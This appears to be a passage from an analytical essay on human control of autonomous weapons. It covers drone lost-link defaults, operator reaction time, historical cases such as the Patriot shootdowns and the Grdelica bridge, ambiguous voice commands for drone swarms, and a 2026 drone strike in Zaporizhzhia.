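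A drone's operator could instead hold down a trigger throughout the dive. The attack would then continue only while the operator actively consented, which is much closer to human approval than to human supervision. But each dive would occupy one operator, and armies want autonomous weapons partly so that one operator can handle many.

### Stop or carry on

Designers have to choose whether, by default, a weapon that loses its link stops and goes to one of the safe states or completes whatever it was doing.

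The Blaze is an example of a weapon that stops. Estonia, Latvia and Belgium have taken delivery of it, according to LIAA, Latvia's investment agency. Accounts of what it does after losing communication differ slightly. Reardon, in *DSEI 2025*, a report for the defence publisher Janes, says the operator chooses between attack, return and self-destruction. Haywood's account of an automatic self-destruct is more plausible, because an operator cannot send that choice over a lost link. It also matches a later article in Business Insider.

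The opposite default is called "target lock". An operator picks a target on the video, the drone's software follows it, and if the link fails, the drone finishes the attack by itself. UNIAN's *Українські БпЛА навчилися вражати ціль, навіть коли РФ глушить зв'язок з оператором*, a Ukrainian summary of Business Insider's reporting, lists several drones and guidance modules that work this way.

Commanders tend to prefer that drones carry on after losing the link, and an example with invented figures shows why. Suppose the link fails in half of 1,000 attacks and operators would have cancelled one attack in twenty. If the drones stop when the link fails, they abandon 500 attacks, of which 475 were sound and 25 were mistakes. If they carry on, all 500 go ahead, including the 25 mistakes. Stopping therefore gives up 19 sound attacks for every mistake it prevents, and this ratio stays the same however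 often the link fails.

The count gives equal weight to a military lorry that escapes and a civilian bus that burns, which no law or army does. The result also depends on how the drone got its target. With target lock, a person has seen the object, and the operator would cancel only after noticing an error or because something had changed. If the drone chose the target while searching alone, nobody has checked it, and the share of attacks that an operator would have cancelled is probably much higher. If that share is one in three, stopping gives up only two sound attacks for each mistake it prevents. The argument for carrying on is therefore strongest when a person has already aimed the drone, and much weaker when the drone is still searching.

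Stopping is also less risky for an interceptor like the Blaze, since its target is a drone with nobody on board and other defences may still catch it. If they do not, the people the interceptor was protecting are left exposed to the drone.

### Why jamming favours carrying on

In June 2025 Ukraine smuggled attack drones into Russia in lorries and struck air bases in an operation called Spiderweb. According to UNIAN, Ukraine said that some of the drones lost their signal and used artificial intelligence to continue along planned routes, and that their warheads activated automatically when the drones detected targets.

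A Ukrainian pilot described the same pressure in The Gaze's *AI Targeting Systems Boost Accuracy of Ukrainian Frontline Drones*, which draws on Reuters. He had hit what appeared to be a Russian tank about 20 kilometres away and said there was "absolutely no way" to have reached it without additional guidance. Trench Art's *When The Russians Jam, Ukraine's Best Strike Drones Navigate By Themselves* (2026) reports that by April 2026 Ukrainian special forces were planning for backup navigation to take over when a link was lost.

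The link often fails when an operator would most need it. The company behind TFL-1, a Ukrainian guidance module, told Litnarovych, a journalist at UNITED24 Media, that the module takes over in the final 500 metres, where pilots often lose contact. The Hornet, an American-made attack drone, can lose its satellite link even without jamming, because a steep dive points its antenna away from the satellite.

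This can move the point of no return earlier. With an intact link, the operator can cancel until *T* − *d* − *r*, the time of impact less the signal's delay and the turning time, which was 2.5 seconds before impact in the earlier example. If the link fails at time *L*, the cancel command has to leave by the earlier of that time and *L* − *d*. For a weapon travelling at 100 kilometres per hour that loses its link 500 metres from the target, the last chance to cancel comes more than 18 seconds before impact. A bus at 50 kilometres per hour travels 250 metres in that time, so a road that was empty when the operator approved the attack may not be empty at impact.

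The operator also cannot know this deadline in advance, because *L* is the moment the jammer takes effect, and by the time the picture freezes it is too late to cancel.

A drone that continues its attack without a link may not hit the target its operator chose. Militarnyi's *American Hornet* mentions reports of misses when the automatic lock failed to allow for small obstacles. With a live link, the operator might see the obstacle and steer around it or break off the attack.

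Reports differ on how much drones in Ukraine do without human control. Semafor's *Militaries mull the use of AI in war* (2026) describes them as increasingly able to choose their own targets when jamming blocks human control. Dmytro Zhluktenko, a former Ukrainian drone operator who now analyses operations, told Business Insider that all systems on the battlefield still kept a human in the loop to a large extent. An interview in TWZ's *Inside Ukraine’s AI-Enabled Drone Campaign Targeting Russian Logistics Deep Behind The Lines* helps to reconcile these accounts. An officer of Ukraine's Azov corps says that his drones can recognise and attack a target without an operator, but that his unit's policy leaves the decision to a person. Once the link fails, that policy holds only if the drone's software enforces it by stopping the attack.

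The same officer estimates that electronic warfare makes up only about 10 per cent of Russia's defences against drones, behind nets, shotguns and interceptors. He values onboard guidance for other reasons, including the ability to launch several drones at once. So better radios alone would not lead designers to go back to making weapons that stop by default.

Better radios are possible, though. Moroziuk (2026), in *'Very difficult to defeat'*, explains how Russia flies attack drones over Kyiv with mesh networks, in which each drone passes on the signals of others. In a strike on a business centre, a second drone circled at nearly three kilometres and relayed video and control signals for the one that hit the building, despite the city's jammers. An operator who can steer a drone until impact can also turn it away, but must still choose to, and this operator was using the link to carry out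 the strike.

Russia's autonomous drones in Zaporizhzhia are at the other extreme. They had no antennas, so they had no link to lose and could only continue their missions. Kramer reports that people had programmed the drone that killed three people in July to fly to a particular petrol station, and that it would probably have chosen the propane tanks as its target by itself. It hit a wall on the way and exploded.

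### One drone in three places

Suppose a winged attack drone has a two-kilogram warhead with its fuze armed, ten minutes of battery and stored terrain images for navigation. Its operator has locked it onto a lorry two kilometres ahead, on the enemy's side of the front. When the link fails, the drone may be above an open field, a town or its own side's troops.

| Default | Above an open field | Above a town | Above its own troops |
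|---|---|---|---|
| Carry on to the lorry | Hits the lorry, whether or not the lock was right | Attacks among traffic with nobody able to stop it | Takes the warhead away from them |
| Circle until the battery is empty | Comes down armed in the field | Comes down armed on the town | Comes down armed among them |
| Return to the launch point | Brings an armed drone home and may reveal the operators | Takes the warhead out of the town | Keeps the warhead above friendly ground |
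| Land at once | Leaves an armed drone to capture | Leaves an armed drone in a street or garden | Puts an armed drone beside them |
| Self-destruct at once | Harms nobody if the field is empty | Drops fragments on the street | Drops fragments on the troops |

Self-destruction over the field is the best choice for everyone except the commander, who wanted the lorry destroyed, but over the town it is among the worst, and leaving is better. In ten minutes at 100 kilometres per hour, the drone would cover nearly 17 kilometres, enough to get clear of most towns and destroy itself over farmland. Russian designers seem to have little interest in this. Beskrestnov warned that drones knocked off target over Kyiv now strike wherever they happen to be (Stanovych, 2026, *Russian drones knocked off target over Kyiv*).

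When the drone is above its own troops, flying on towards the enemy protects them best, provided the lorry it has locked onto is the enemy's. If the lorry is friendly, flying on is the worst of the five options. If the fuze had not yet armed, landing would be the obvious choice.

Designers could make the fallback depend on the drone's location. The drone would carry a map marked with towns and friendly positions, or the operator would set a fallback for each stretch of the route before launch. Both methods require the drone to know where it is, often while someone is jamming its satellite navigation. They also require current information about where people are, and troops move within hours. One of the experts in UNN's *Without GPS and constant communication* warns that an error during a long autonomous flight could make a drone a threat to friendly forces or civilians, and a fallback that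 relies on the same navigation would be affected by the same error.

Varied defaults also make drones harder to predict. George Mason University's *UAS Loss of Link Procedure Evaluation Methodology* raised this problem for unarmed aircraft. Their makers and operators used different lost-link procedures, so air traffic controllers were unsure what a drone would do next. Soldiers beneath an armed drone need to know this even more. But an enemy can exploit predictable behaviour. If drones always leave towns when they lose their link, an army with jammers has a reason to park its lorries in towns, which puts civilians at greater risk from other weapons.

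No default helps if the link fails too late for the drone to change course. If the link fails three seconds before impact and the drone needs two seconds to turn aside, it has one second to detect the loss. If its timer is longer than that, it will continue the attack whatever its default.

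## Whether the operator has time to cancel

Even when the link works until impact, the operator needs time to notice that something is wrong, judge whether to cancel and press the control. A cancellation works only if these steps, the signal's delay and the weapon's response all fit between the moment the weapon selects its target and its last chance to turn away.

### The time budget

Suppose, for illustration, that a drone flying at 40 metres per second selects a target 600 metres ahead and can break off its attack until it is 50 metres away. It covers those 550 metres in 13.75 seconds. The operator takes three seconds to notice a mistake, six to judge it and one to press the control. The link adds half a second and the drone's response adds one second. Cancellation takes 11.5 seconds in all, so it works with 2.25 seconds to spare.

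Now suppose that two drones select targets at the same moment and the operator deals with them in turn.

| Seconds | First drone | Second drone |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting for the operator | 0 | 10 |
| Noticing | 3 | 3 |
| Judging | 6 | 6 |
| Acting | 1 | 1 |
| Link delay | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Weapon response | 1 | 1 |
| Total needed | 11.5 | 21.5 |
| Available | 13.75 | 13.75 |

The second drone hits its target after 15 seconds, while the operator is still judging the attack. Even an operator who noticed both mistakes at once would need 18.5 seconds to stop the second drone. A single command that cancelled both attacks would arrive in time. It would be sensible if the drones ran the same software and the first had plainly mistaken a bus for a lorry, but it would cancel the second attack even if that one was sound.

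Allowing for the link delay and the drone's response, the point of no return comes 12.25 seconds after the drone selects its target.

The example favours the operator by assuming that the mistake is visible from the start. A drone's camera shows more detail as the drone gets closer, so the operator can judge the target better as the time left to cancel runs out. If the target only becomes recognisable as a bus at 400 metres, 8.75 seconds remain before the drone can no longer break off. The operator needs ten seconds, so is too late even when watching only one drone. The operator also has to take those ten seconds for every attack, because nobody knows beforehand which ones are mistakes.

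### How long people take

*Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (Scharre, 2016), a report for CNAS, quotes an account of a strike that was cancelled during the Kosovo war. On 17 April 1999, two American F-15E jets were sent to destroy a radar in Serbia. A crew member steered the bomb using the picture from an infrared camera in its nose. Twelve seconds before impact the picture became clearer, and the crew saw what looked like a church steeple. Three seconds before impact the crew member announced that he was ditching the bomb and steered it into an empty field several hundred metres away. The recording later showed a church and nothing anyone could positively identify as a radar.

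That decision took about nine seconds, close to the invented figure of ten. But the man who made it was already watching the picture because he was steering the bomb himself. Someone who supervises an autonomous weapon does not steer it and may be looking at something else.

Research on automated cars gives some idea of how long an operator may need to intervene. In 2017 Alexander Eriksson and Neville Stanton, at the University of Southampton, put 26 people in a simulated car that drove itself at 70 miles per hour and asked them from time to time to take back control. The drivers took between about 2 and 26 seconds, and their times were longer and more varied when they had been reading. They faced no emergency, and would probably have responded faster to an urgent alarm. But the car prompted them to act, whereas a weapon that has misidentified its target gives no such signal. The spread matters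 more than the average, because a cancellation window long enough for a typical response can still be too short for a slow one.

Attention also declines during a long watch. Norman Mackworth, a British psychologist, studied this in the 1940s because radar operators on anti-submarine patrols were missing echoes. His volunteers spent two hours watching a pointer move around a blank dial in equal steps, and had to press a key whenever it made a double step. They missed about one double step in six during the first half-hour and about one in four after that.

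Mackworth's volunteers had something to detect every few minutes. A good weapon would make mistakes far less often, and people are worse at finding rare things. In 2005 the psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and his colleagues had people search images resembling baggage scans for tools. The searchers missed 7 per cent of the tools when half the images contained one, and 30 per cent when only one image in a hundred did. An operator supervising a more accurate weapon may therefore catch a smaller share of its mistakes, although there would be fewer to catch.

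### Many weapons and one operator

When an operator supervises several weapons at once, one weapon may have to wait while the operator deals with another, which leaves less time to cancel. In 2007 Mary Cummings and Stephanie Guerlain published an experiment in which 42 US Navy personnel each supervised 8, 12 or 16 simulated missiles in flight and redirected them to urgent new targets. Performance and situational awareness fell significantly at 16 missiles. Cummings and Guerlain also suggested that performance declines once operators are busy for more than about 70 per cent of the time.

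That threshold would be too lenient for cancellations. Suppose an operator supervises several of the invented drones, and each selects a target at random moments, on average once every ten minutes. If one drone selects a target less than 7.75 seconds after another, the operator will still be busy with the first target when the last chance to start on the second passes. This affects about 1 per cent of attacks with two drones, 11 per cent with ten and nearly half with fifty. With 42 drones, an operator who spends ten seconds on each attack is busy 70 per cent of the time and reaches at least two attacks in five too late to cancel them. Real attacks would bunch together much more, since many drones are usually sent so that they arrive at once.

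Julie Adams of Oregon State University and her colleagues studied American field exercises in which a single commander directed more than a hundred ground and air robots. They estimated the commander's workload from body sensors and found that it often reached overload, though only for a few minutes at a time, and the commander still completed the missions. This is good evidence that one person can direct a swarm by giving it general tasks, but weak evidence that the same person could veto individual attacks, because many drones can select targets and strike within a few minutes.

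### The train at Grdelica

On 12 April 1999, five days before the attack that ended in the empty field, another American crew dropped a guided bomb on a railway bridge over the Grdelica gorge in Serbia. A five-carriage passenger train reached the bridge while the bomb was in flight. A committee at the ICTY, the United Nations tribunal for crimes committed in the Yugoslav wars, found that at least 10 people had died and at least 15 had been injured.

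NATO's commander, General Wesley Clark, said at a press conference that the pilot had released the bomb from many miles away and was staring at his aiming point on a screen about five inches across. The pilot noticed movement less than a second before impact, too late to divert the bomb, which cut one of the coaches in half.

Ekkehard Wenz, a German who analysed the released cockpit video, disputed this account. He argued that the video ran faster than the real events, so the man guiding the bomb had considerably longer to react than it suggested, and that the man hit the train on purpose. The committee rejected the claim of intent because the crosshairs stayed on the bridge throughout. It did not settle the video's speed, but concluded that even on Wenz's figures the man probably had less than 7 or 8 seconds to react, while also coping with a fast aircraft in a combat zone.

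Eight seconds would not have been enough for the hypothetical operator, who needs ten before the cancel signal is sent. A crew watching for trains might have cancelled in time, but this crew was concentrating on the aiming point, as the task required, and the train entered from the edge of the picture. Operators of other supervised weapons could have the same problem if the display centres on the target. An operator is most likely to notice a bus by watching the roads leading to the target, which a close-up view leaves out.

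The crew then circled back and aimed a second bomb at the far end of the bridge, but the train had slid forward after the first impact, and the second bomb hit it too. Clark said that smoke and cloud had hidden the train. The committee was divided over whether the second attack involved recklessness, but agreed that the tribunal should not investigate the incident.

The crew did not have to decide within seconds whether to release the second bomb. They knew they had hit a train, they could not see the bridge clearly, and they could have left. According to Clark, the pilot believed he still had to accomplish his mission. More time would therefore not have saved the people on the train from the second bomb unless the crew had been more willing to abandon the attack. A supervisor who has a quota of vehicles to destroy could face the same pressure.

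### The Patriot shootdowns

Patriot, an American air-defence system, can either wait for its crew to approve each shot or fire automatically. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, it shot down two friendly aircraft less than two weeks apart, killing three airmen.

The first was a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait in the early hours of 23 March, local time. According to the Ministry of Defence's summary of the British inquiry, *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), the jet had just begun its descent, at about 18,000 feet, when a symbol on a Patriot crew's display showed an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, coming straight at them. The system sent a coded "identification friend or foe" (IFF) radio signal, which friendly aircraft answer automatically, and received no reply. The crew fired in what they believed was self-defence, killing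 both men on the Tornado. Scharre notes that the system was in a semi-autonomous mode, so a human approved the shot.

The inquiry traced the false classification to several faults, none of which the crew could have seen on their screen:

- The computer's description of an anti-radiation missile covered the many types in use worldwide, so it was broad enough to fit a descending jet. The inquiry board thought it should have been based on the missiles that Iraq was known to have.
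- The Tornado's encrypted IFF had failed, probably because it had lost power, and the fault may not have triggered a cockpit warning.
- The battery had not loaded the codes for a second, unencrypted IFF mode, which all coalition aircraft used.
- The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew relied on a radio relay through a neighbouring battery and lacked the wider picture of the airspace. The inquiry calls this "autonomous" operation, meaning that the crew was cut off from headquarters.

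The crew had about a minute to decide, five times what the invented operator needs, but FlightGlobal reports that they were also monitoring up to 50 tracks. The Ministry of Defence found that if they had held their fire, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. But the army had trained Patriot crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. Their training covered generic threats and did not focus on spotting false alarms.

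Waiting was also dangerous, because if the track had been a real missile, the crew would have lost their radar and perhaps their lives. By contrast, the operator of a drone hunting a lorry can use every available second at little personal risk.

US Central Command found no negligence. According to DVIDS's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004), its investigators attributed the misidentification to the failure of the jet's transponder. The British list of eight contributory factors is more useful for judging the human check, because it includes the rules of engagement and the crew's training. If the training was also at fault, repairing the transponder would not have been enough, because the crew would probably have approved the next false track too.

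Several of the British recommendations concerned airspace planning and liaison between commands. Others called for the Royal Air Force to check every jet's IFF with a controller after take-off, and to modify the Tornado so that the cockpit warning covered every kind of IFF failure. Scharre writes that American commanders ordered Patriot batteries into standby to prevent automatic firing. A day after the Tornado was lost, a Patriot radar locked onto an American F-16, and the pilot destroyed the radar without killing anyone.

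On 2 April the standby order failed to protect Lieutenant Nathan White, who was flying an F/A-18 back to the aircraft carrier Kitty Hawk. Two Patriot batteries reported an incoming Iraqi missile. According to the American investigation, quoted in NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown*, the command centre "had to quickly launch a countermissile" and ordered the battery that seemed to be under attack to launch status.

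There was no missile, and the track probably came from electromagnetic interference. According to Scharre, the operator meant only to prepare the system by bringing it to "ready", but the system was in automatic mode, in which "ready" meant permission to fire. The operator either did not know this or had forgotten it. A Patriot missile launched at the false track then hit White's jet. Investigators never established why, but the missile may have locked onto the nearest real aircraft once it switched on its seeker.

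The operator could no longer prevent the launch after pressing a control that seemed to begin the decision. A design with a standby state has to make clear which control ends standby and how long the operator then has before the weapon fires.

The two friendly aircraft made up 18 per cent of Patriot's 11 engagements in the war, a proportion Army investigators called unacceptable. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, observed that with 60 Patriot batteries and 41,000 coalition flights, batteries had millions of opportunities to see a friendly aircraft, so even a very rare fault would cause deaths. Scharre quotes the board's remark that IFF had already performed badly in many exercises. SpaceNews reports that the board also thought the systems were too autonomous and that operators should have had a greater role in choosing targets. Scharre writes that the Army has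 since fixed the problems with both the system and the training.

In a similar mistake in December 2024, the American cruiser Gettysburg shot down a jet from the carrier Harry S. Truman. According to Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos*, which describes the Navy's investigation, the first sign that something was seriously wrong came when the carrier group's military lawyer saw friendly markers on a track that others had identified as a cruise missile.

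### Scharre's argument about damage

Scharre assumes that some failures are inevitable in complex systems, so designers must also limit the harm a failure can do. He uses "damage potential" to mean the harm a system can cause before a human corrects it. For a weapon, this depends on the warhead and the type of target, the rate of attack, the amount of ammunition, the area the weapon can reach and the time until someone regains control.

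An invented example shows how these factors combine. Suppose that a faulty drone carries eight missiles and makes a wrong attack every two minutes. If the operator regains control after six minutes, the drone makes three wrong attacks. If nobody can regain control, it makes eight before running out of missiles. If twenty drones share the fault, the totals are 60 and 160. People also make mistakes, but Scharre points out that thousands of soldiers are very unlikely to make the same mistake in the same way at the same time.

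Scharre compares weapons that could use the same radar-seeking sensor and make the same identification error. The HARM, an American missile fired at a known or suspected radar, flies for about four and a half minutes and can find a wrong target only within its narrow field of view. The Harpy, an Israeli loitering munition, searches a wide area for more than two and a half hours, so it has far more chances to find a wrong target. Its operator can decide not to launch another Harpy, but may be unable to recall those already in the air. A hypothetical autonomous drone with several missiles would be worse than either. If a person had to approve each of the drone's targets, a wrong identification would cause at most one wrong attack before the next human decision.

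Scharre therefore values the human mainly as a fail-safe who limits the damage. He does not expect the human to prevent the first failure, since an operator may not learn that a system is failing until after it has failed. On this view, the Patriot crews succeeded in one respect, because they regained control after two shootdowns, before the system could cause many more.

The sequence of events only partly supports this. Commanders stepped in after the Tornado was shot down, which reduced the number of automatic shots. But a Patriot locked onto the F-16 a day later, and the standby order created the "ready" step that the next crew misunderstood. Nobody can know how many aircraft an unsupervised Patriot would have destroyed, but the repeated firing on friendly aircraft that Scharre describes from training exercises suggests more than two.

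Scharre himself has doubts about the fail-safe. He thinks that fast weapons could give their operators only an "illusion of control", as a steering wheel in a self-driving car does for an inattentive passenger on a busy motorway. Even an operator who is watching closely may misunderstand the machine. At the Three Mile Island nuclear power station in 1979, the operators acted within 13 seconds of the first fault. They took eight minutes to discover that one valve was closed and two hours and 20 minutes to discover that another was stuck open, and they made mistakes in the meantime. The pilots of Air France Flight 447 recognised within 11 seconds that their speed readings had failed, but still crashed an aircraft that had been flying normally.

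When Scharre wrote, teams of a human and a computer played better chess than either alone in slow games. In games with only 30 to 60 seconds per player, the human added nothing and could introduce errors. Scharre compares this to the situation of operators of defensive weapons during a missile raid. The comparison also applies to the drone in the time budget, whose operator has less than 14 seconds, except that a drone, unlike a chess program, lacks complete information about its surroundings, such as what is behind the next building.

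### Giving the operator more time

The simplest way to give the operator more time is to slow the weapon. At 20 metres per second, the hypothetical drone has 27.5 seconds between selecting its target and its last chance to break off, so the operator could stop two drones in turn but not three. However, a slower drone is easier to shoot down and gives the target longer to escape, and missiles cannot fly slowly. Selecting targets from further away also adds time. At 40 metres per second, the operator could stop two drones if they selected their targets from 910 metres. At that distance the camera would show the target in less detail, so the operator would spend part of the extra time waiting for a usable picture.

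Giving each operator fewer weapons shortens the queue but needs more people. Armies short of soldiers have little reason to accept that, and Work's objection about the 40 submunitions of the CBU-105 applies here too. Limiting how many drones can attack at once would need fewer people. If the software kept the second drone searching until the operator had finished with the first, the operator would have the full 13.75 seconds for each attack and could still supervise several drones that spend most of their time searching. This would suit a patrol over a road much better than an attack meant to overwhelm defences with many drones at once.

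A warning before the weapon commits can also give the operator time to cancel. If each drone circled for ten seconds after announcing its target, the operator in the example would have 23.75 seconds and could stop both. To be useful, the warning has to show the evidence as well as the conclusion. The Patriot crew who fired on the Tornado saw a symbol for a missile. It would have helped them to see that the track fitted a very broad description and that their battery lacked one set of IFF codes. Warnings also become less useful when there are too many. The control room at Three Mile Island had about 2,000 alarms, and the operators could not tell which to trust.

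The most thorough change is to require approval, so that a slow operator delays an attack instead of letting it go ahead. The second drone in the example would wait. Scharre prefers this arrangement wherever communications allow it, because it keeps one failure from leading to the next. He compares it to the automatic halts that stock exchanges impose when prices fall too quickly. He also thinks a low-bandwidth link could carry a request for approval, including a picture of the target, which would make approval possible where the enemy jams most signals.

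His example is C-RAM, an American system that shoots down rockets and mortar rounds fired at military bases. The computer tracks the incoming round, aims the gun and marks areas around friendly aircraft where it must not fire. An operator then checks that the target is a rocket or mortar round and presses a button to authorise the shot. This is good evidence that an operator can approve shots quickly enough even against very fast targets, provided the machine has already done everything else. The arrangement does not suit every defence, since a large raid could still produce more targets than an operator can approve.

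Meaningful approval also requires the operator to think about the request. Firlej and Taeihagh (2020), in *Regulating human control over autonomous systems*, quote the American delegation in Geneva as saying that an operator who only reflexively presses a button exercises "little, if any, judgment". The Patriot crew approved the shot at the Tornado, and Scharre cites Army researchers who blamed automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output even when other evidence contradicts it.

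Requiring an operator's approval is likely to work best when refusing does little harm. The Patriot crew had a minute to decide and thought they would be hit if they refused, so the time pressure pushed them towards firing. An attack drone operator who refuses because the picture is unclear usually loses only a target, and the drone can keep searching.

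## Underspecified commands

An operator who has time to cancel an attack also needs to know what the cancellation will affect, which depends on the original order. An underspecified command leaves the weapon to determine something, such as which object to attack or when to stop. A soldier given an incomplete order can ask about it or work out what the commander intends. A weapon's software needs a value for every setting, so it fills the gap with a default an engineer chose earlier or with whatever its trained model rates as most likely.

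### What a complete attack order fixes

A complete attack order specifies six things. The table shows what a drone that hunts armoured vehicles might do if its commander left out one of the six.

| Part of the order | Complete version | What the drone may do without it |
|---|---|---|
| Target type | Tracked vehicles with a gun turret | Attack anything on its stored list of targets |
| Place | Area A, with coordinates for its corners | Search as far as its battery allows |
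| Time | From 06:00 to 06:40 | Search until the battery runs low |
| Number of attacks | Two | Attack until it runs out of missiles |
| Exceptions | Nothing within 300 metres of the hospital | Attack anything of the right type |
| Conditions for stopping | Break off if another vehicle comes within 50 metres of the target | Continue until impact |

All of these defaults widen the attack, because software normally treats a missing limit as no limit. A designer could instead prevent the drone from attacking until someone has filled in every part of the command. This would annoy commanders in a hurry, but they would find any omission before launch.

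An order can also be unclear even when every part is present. "Two attacks" might mean two shots or two destroyed tanks. If ten drones receive the order and cannot communicate with each other, each counts only its own shots, so together they may make twenty attacks.

American policy covers some of these gaps. *DoDD 3000.09* (2023) requires a weapon to break off or ask for input if it cannot stay within the intended time, area and other limits. Scharre (2023) notes that the previous version limited only time. The 2023 directive does not specifically mention the number of attacks or the exceptions, so these depend on what the commander thinks to include. A further update is pending, according to Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*.

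### Orders in plain language

An operator who speaks an order can leave out a part without anybody noticing, whereas a menu can block the order until every box is filled in. The US military wants its personnel to command groups of drones by speaking to them.

On 13 January 2026, the Defense Innovation Unit (DIU), which brings commercial technology into the American military, announced a $100 million competition that it runs with the Navy and the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group (DAWG) (*DIU and DAWG Launch Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator Prize Challenge*, 2026). They want software that turns a commander's intent, expressed by voice, text or touch, into instructions for machines. Lieutenant General Frank Donovan, then head of DAWG, told companies that people should command in plain language that expresses "desired effects, constraints, timing, and priorities", according to Breaking Defense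 (2026).

The guidance for companies includes a sample order for drones to hold position, save their batteries and wait for further tasks "unless a threat crosses Line Bravo". The order does not define a threat or say whether the drones should attack, follow or report one. It also does not say whether an attack may continue after the threat has gone back over the line. Soldiers who have trained together would probably know the answers. A language model would also produce answers, but its instructions to the drones might look as definite as if the commander had settled these points.

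Some people involved want language models to do nothing but translate commands. The Los Angeles Times' *OpenAI voice technology picked for Pentagon's drone swarm competition* (2026) cites unnamed people who said OpenAI's model would only convert spoken commands into digital instructions and would have no authority over targets. The Decoder's *Musk's companies join Pentagon competition for voice-controlled autonomous drone swarms* reports that several defence officials favour the same limit, although later phases of the contest include finding and attacking targets.

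This restriction is weaker than it sounds, because the software has to fill in details missing from the command when it translates it. To convert "attack the armour in the valley" into instructions, it has to choose the boundaries of the valley, a list of vehicle types and a time to stop, so a model with no authority over targets would still affect which vehicles the drones attacked.

Radio operators deal with a similar problem by repeating an order back to the person who gave it. The software could similarly display all six parts of the translated order and mark the ones it filled in itself. This would take seconds and could happen before launch, while the link still works. The commander would probably spot a wrong area on a map more easily than a wrong entry in a long list of vehicles.

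On 19 November 2026 the Department of War, as the Department of Defense now calls itself, announced that it had advanced the programme. Newsroom America's *Pentagon Advances Software to Let One Operator Command Mixed Drone Fleets* (2026) carried the announcement, which presents the software as a way to reduce operators' workload. ExecutiveGov's *DOW’s Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator Moves Ahead* adds that companies face increasingly difficult rounds with live tests, and that the department will publish the results when the competition ends. Until then, the public has little basis for judging how often the software misreads an order.

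### What "cancel the last command" cancels

An operator orders a drone to "search area A and attack armour". Ten minutes later the operator adds "extend to area B", then sees something wrong and cancels the last command.

If the drone's software treats the cancellation as an undo, it deletes the extension and the drone keeps attacking in area A, but if it treats the cancellation as a halt, the drone stops attacking everywhere. The operator could have wanted either. An operator who has just seen refugees in area B may be content for the drone to keep attacking in area A. But if the drone is diving at a tractor in area A, undoing the extension won't save the driver, and the operator may see "cancelled" on the screen and look away.

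An undo is even more dangerous when the last command was a restriction. If the operator has just told the drone to spare a market, undoing that order removes the market's protection. If the last command was to halt, undoing it restarts the attack. If two people control the drone, an undo may cancel a colleague's routine instruction to climb instead of the command the operator meant to cancel.

Designers could adopt several rules:

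| Rule | Refugees appear in area B | The drone dives at a tractor in area A | The last order was to spare a market |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undo the last order | Leaves B and keeps hunting in A | The dive continues | The market loses its protection |
| Drop the current target | Keeps searching both areas | The dive stops, but the drone may choose the tractor again | The market stays protected |
| Halt everything | Stops in both areas | The dive stops | The market stays protected |
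| Halt, then let the operator choose which orders to resume | Stops, and the operator can resume the search in A | The dive stops, and the operator can exclude the tractor | The market stays protected |

Even in the first column, an undo needs a further rule for attacks already under way. If the drone is tracking a vehicle in area B when the operator withdraws the extension, software that changes only the search area would let the drone finish the attack.

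The best rule for an attack drone is to halt and then let the operator choose what to resume. This takes some time and may mean missing a few targets, but the operator can work out what went wrong after the danger has passed. The rule is also safer if the link fails just after the command, because a halted drone holds fire, while after an undo it would go on hunting in area A with nobody able to stop it. A ship's gun also needs a control that drops a single target.

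A more general safeguard is that a cancellation should never permit an attack that was forbidden just before it. If *P* is the set of attacks the drone may make before the cancellation and *P′* is the set afterwards, *P′* must lie within *P*. A halt always meets this condition because it leaves *P′* empty. An undo breaks it whenever the last order forbade an attack that had been permitted. An operator who wanted to lift the market's protection would have to send a new order.

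With voice control, a language model would also have to decide what "that" means in "cancel that". A button or a fixed stop word that bypasses the model would avoid this problem, much as the Army Research Laboratory's kill switch bypasses the flight controller.

### The petrol station in Zaporizhzhia

On 6 July 2026 a small Russian drone came down towards a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia, a Ukrainian city less than 20 kilometres from the front. It hit the wall of a nearby building and exploded, killing Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student, and two men aged 41 and 48. Early reports counted nine injured, according to Outlook India.

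The drone was a Molniya, a cheap model, flying in a group of about six. Kramer, who reported on the attack for the New York Times, spoke to Ukrainian commanders, drone experts and the forensic team that examined the wreckage. They concluded that no human pilot was guiding the drone.

On their account, the operators chose this petrol station as the location, and the software's training determined the types of target, which included propane tanks. The drone was left to select a particular tank or something else on the software's list. Kramer mentions no exceptions or conditions for stopping, and without an antenna the drone could not receive a cancel command by radio.

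The evidence for different parts of this account varies in strength:

| Claim | Basis |
|---|---|
| Drones of this type carried small Nvidia computers | Reporters photographed the computers in two other drones, and Nvidia confirmed the model |
| The drones had no antennas and sent no radio signals | Ukrainian investigators and officials |
| The software had learned to recognise propane tanks | Ukrainian experts who read the code on an unencrypted computer |
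| Operators sent the drone to this petrol station | Conclusion of Ukrainian experts and officials |
| The drone would have chosen a propane tank | Inference, which the experts themselves call only the most likely explanation |

Meduza's *NYT* (2026) points out that the New York Times article does not show the wreckage of the drone that killed the three people. Russia has not publicly confirmed that the drone selected its own target.

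The missing antenna does not prove that the drone chose its target, because a drone without one could be following a programmed route, as Rzeczpospolita's *Rosja testuje nową broń AI. Są pierwsze ofiary* notes. The Nvidia computer does not prove it either, because a drone could use one solely to navigate by comparing the ground with stored images. The code is therefore the most important evidence, and Ukrainian officials and experts have described its contents. In Los Angeles Times' *U.N. warns of ‘moral red line’ on killer robots*, the computer scientist Stuart Russell relies on the combination of no antenna, a powerful computer and target categories learned in advance. Together these make the Ukrainian account likely, though not certain.

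Kateryna Bondar, an analyst at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, said this would be the first documented case of a Russian drone with such a system killing civilians. Autonomous weapons may have killed soldiers before then. The Los Angeles Times article cites a Ukrainian official who said drones killed Russian soldiers in a one-off test two years earlier.

It is also unclear what the software contributed to the deaths, because nobody knows whether the drone had already selected an object when it crashed. Even if its operators had specified one particular tank, it might have hit the same wall. The strike may not have been a misidentification either. Local air-defence officials say Russia has been aiming these experimental drones at fuel pumps and propane tanks, as well as at military recruitment centres, so the software may have been searching for what its developers had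 trained it to find.

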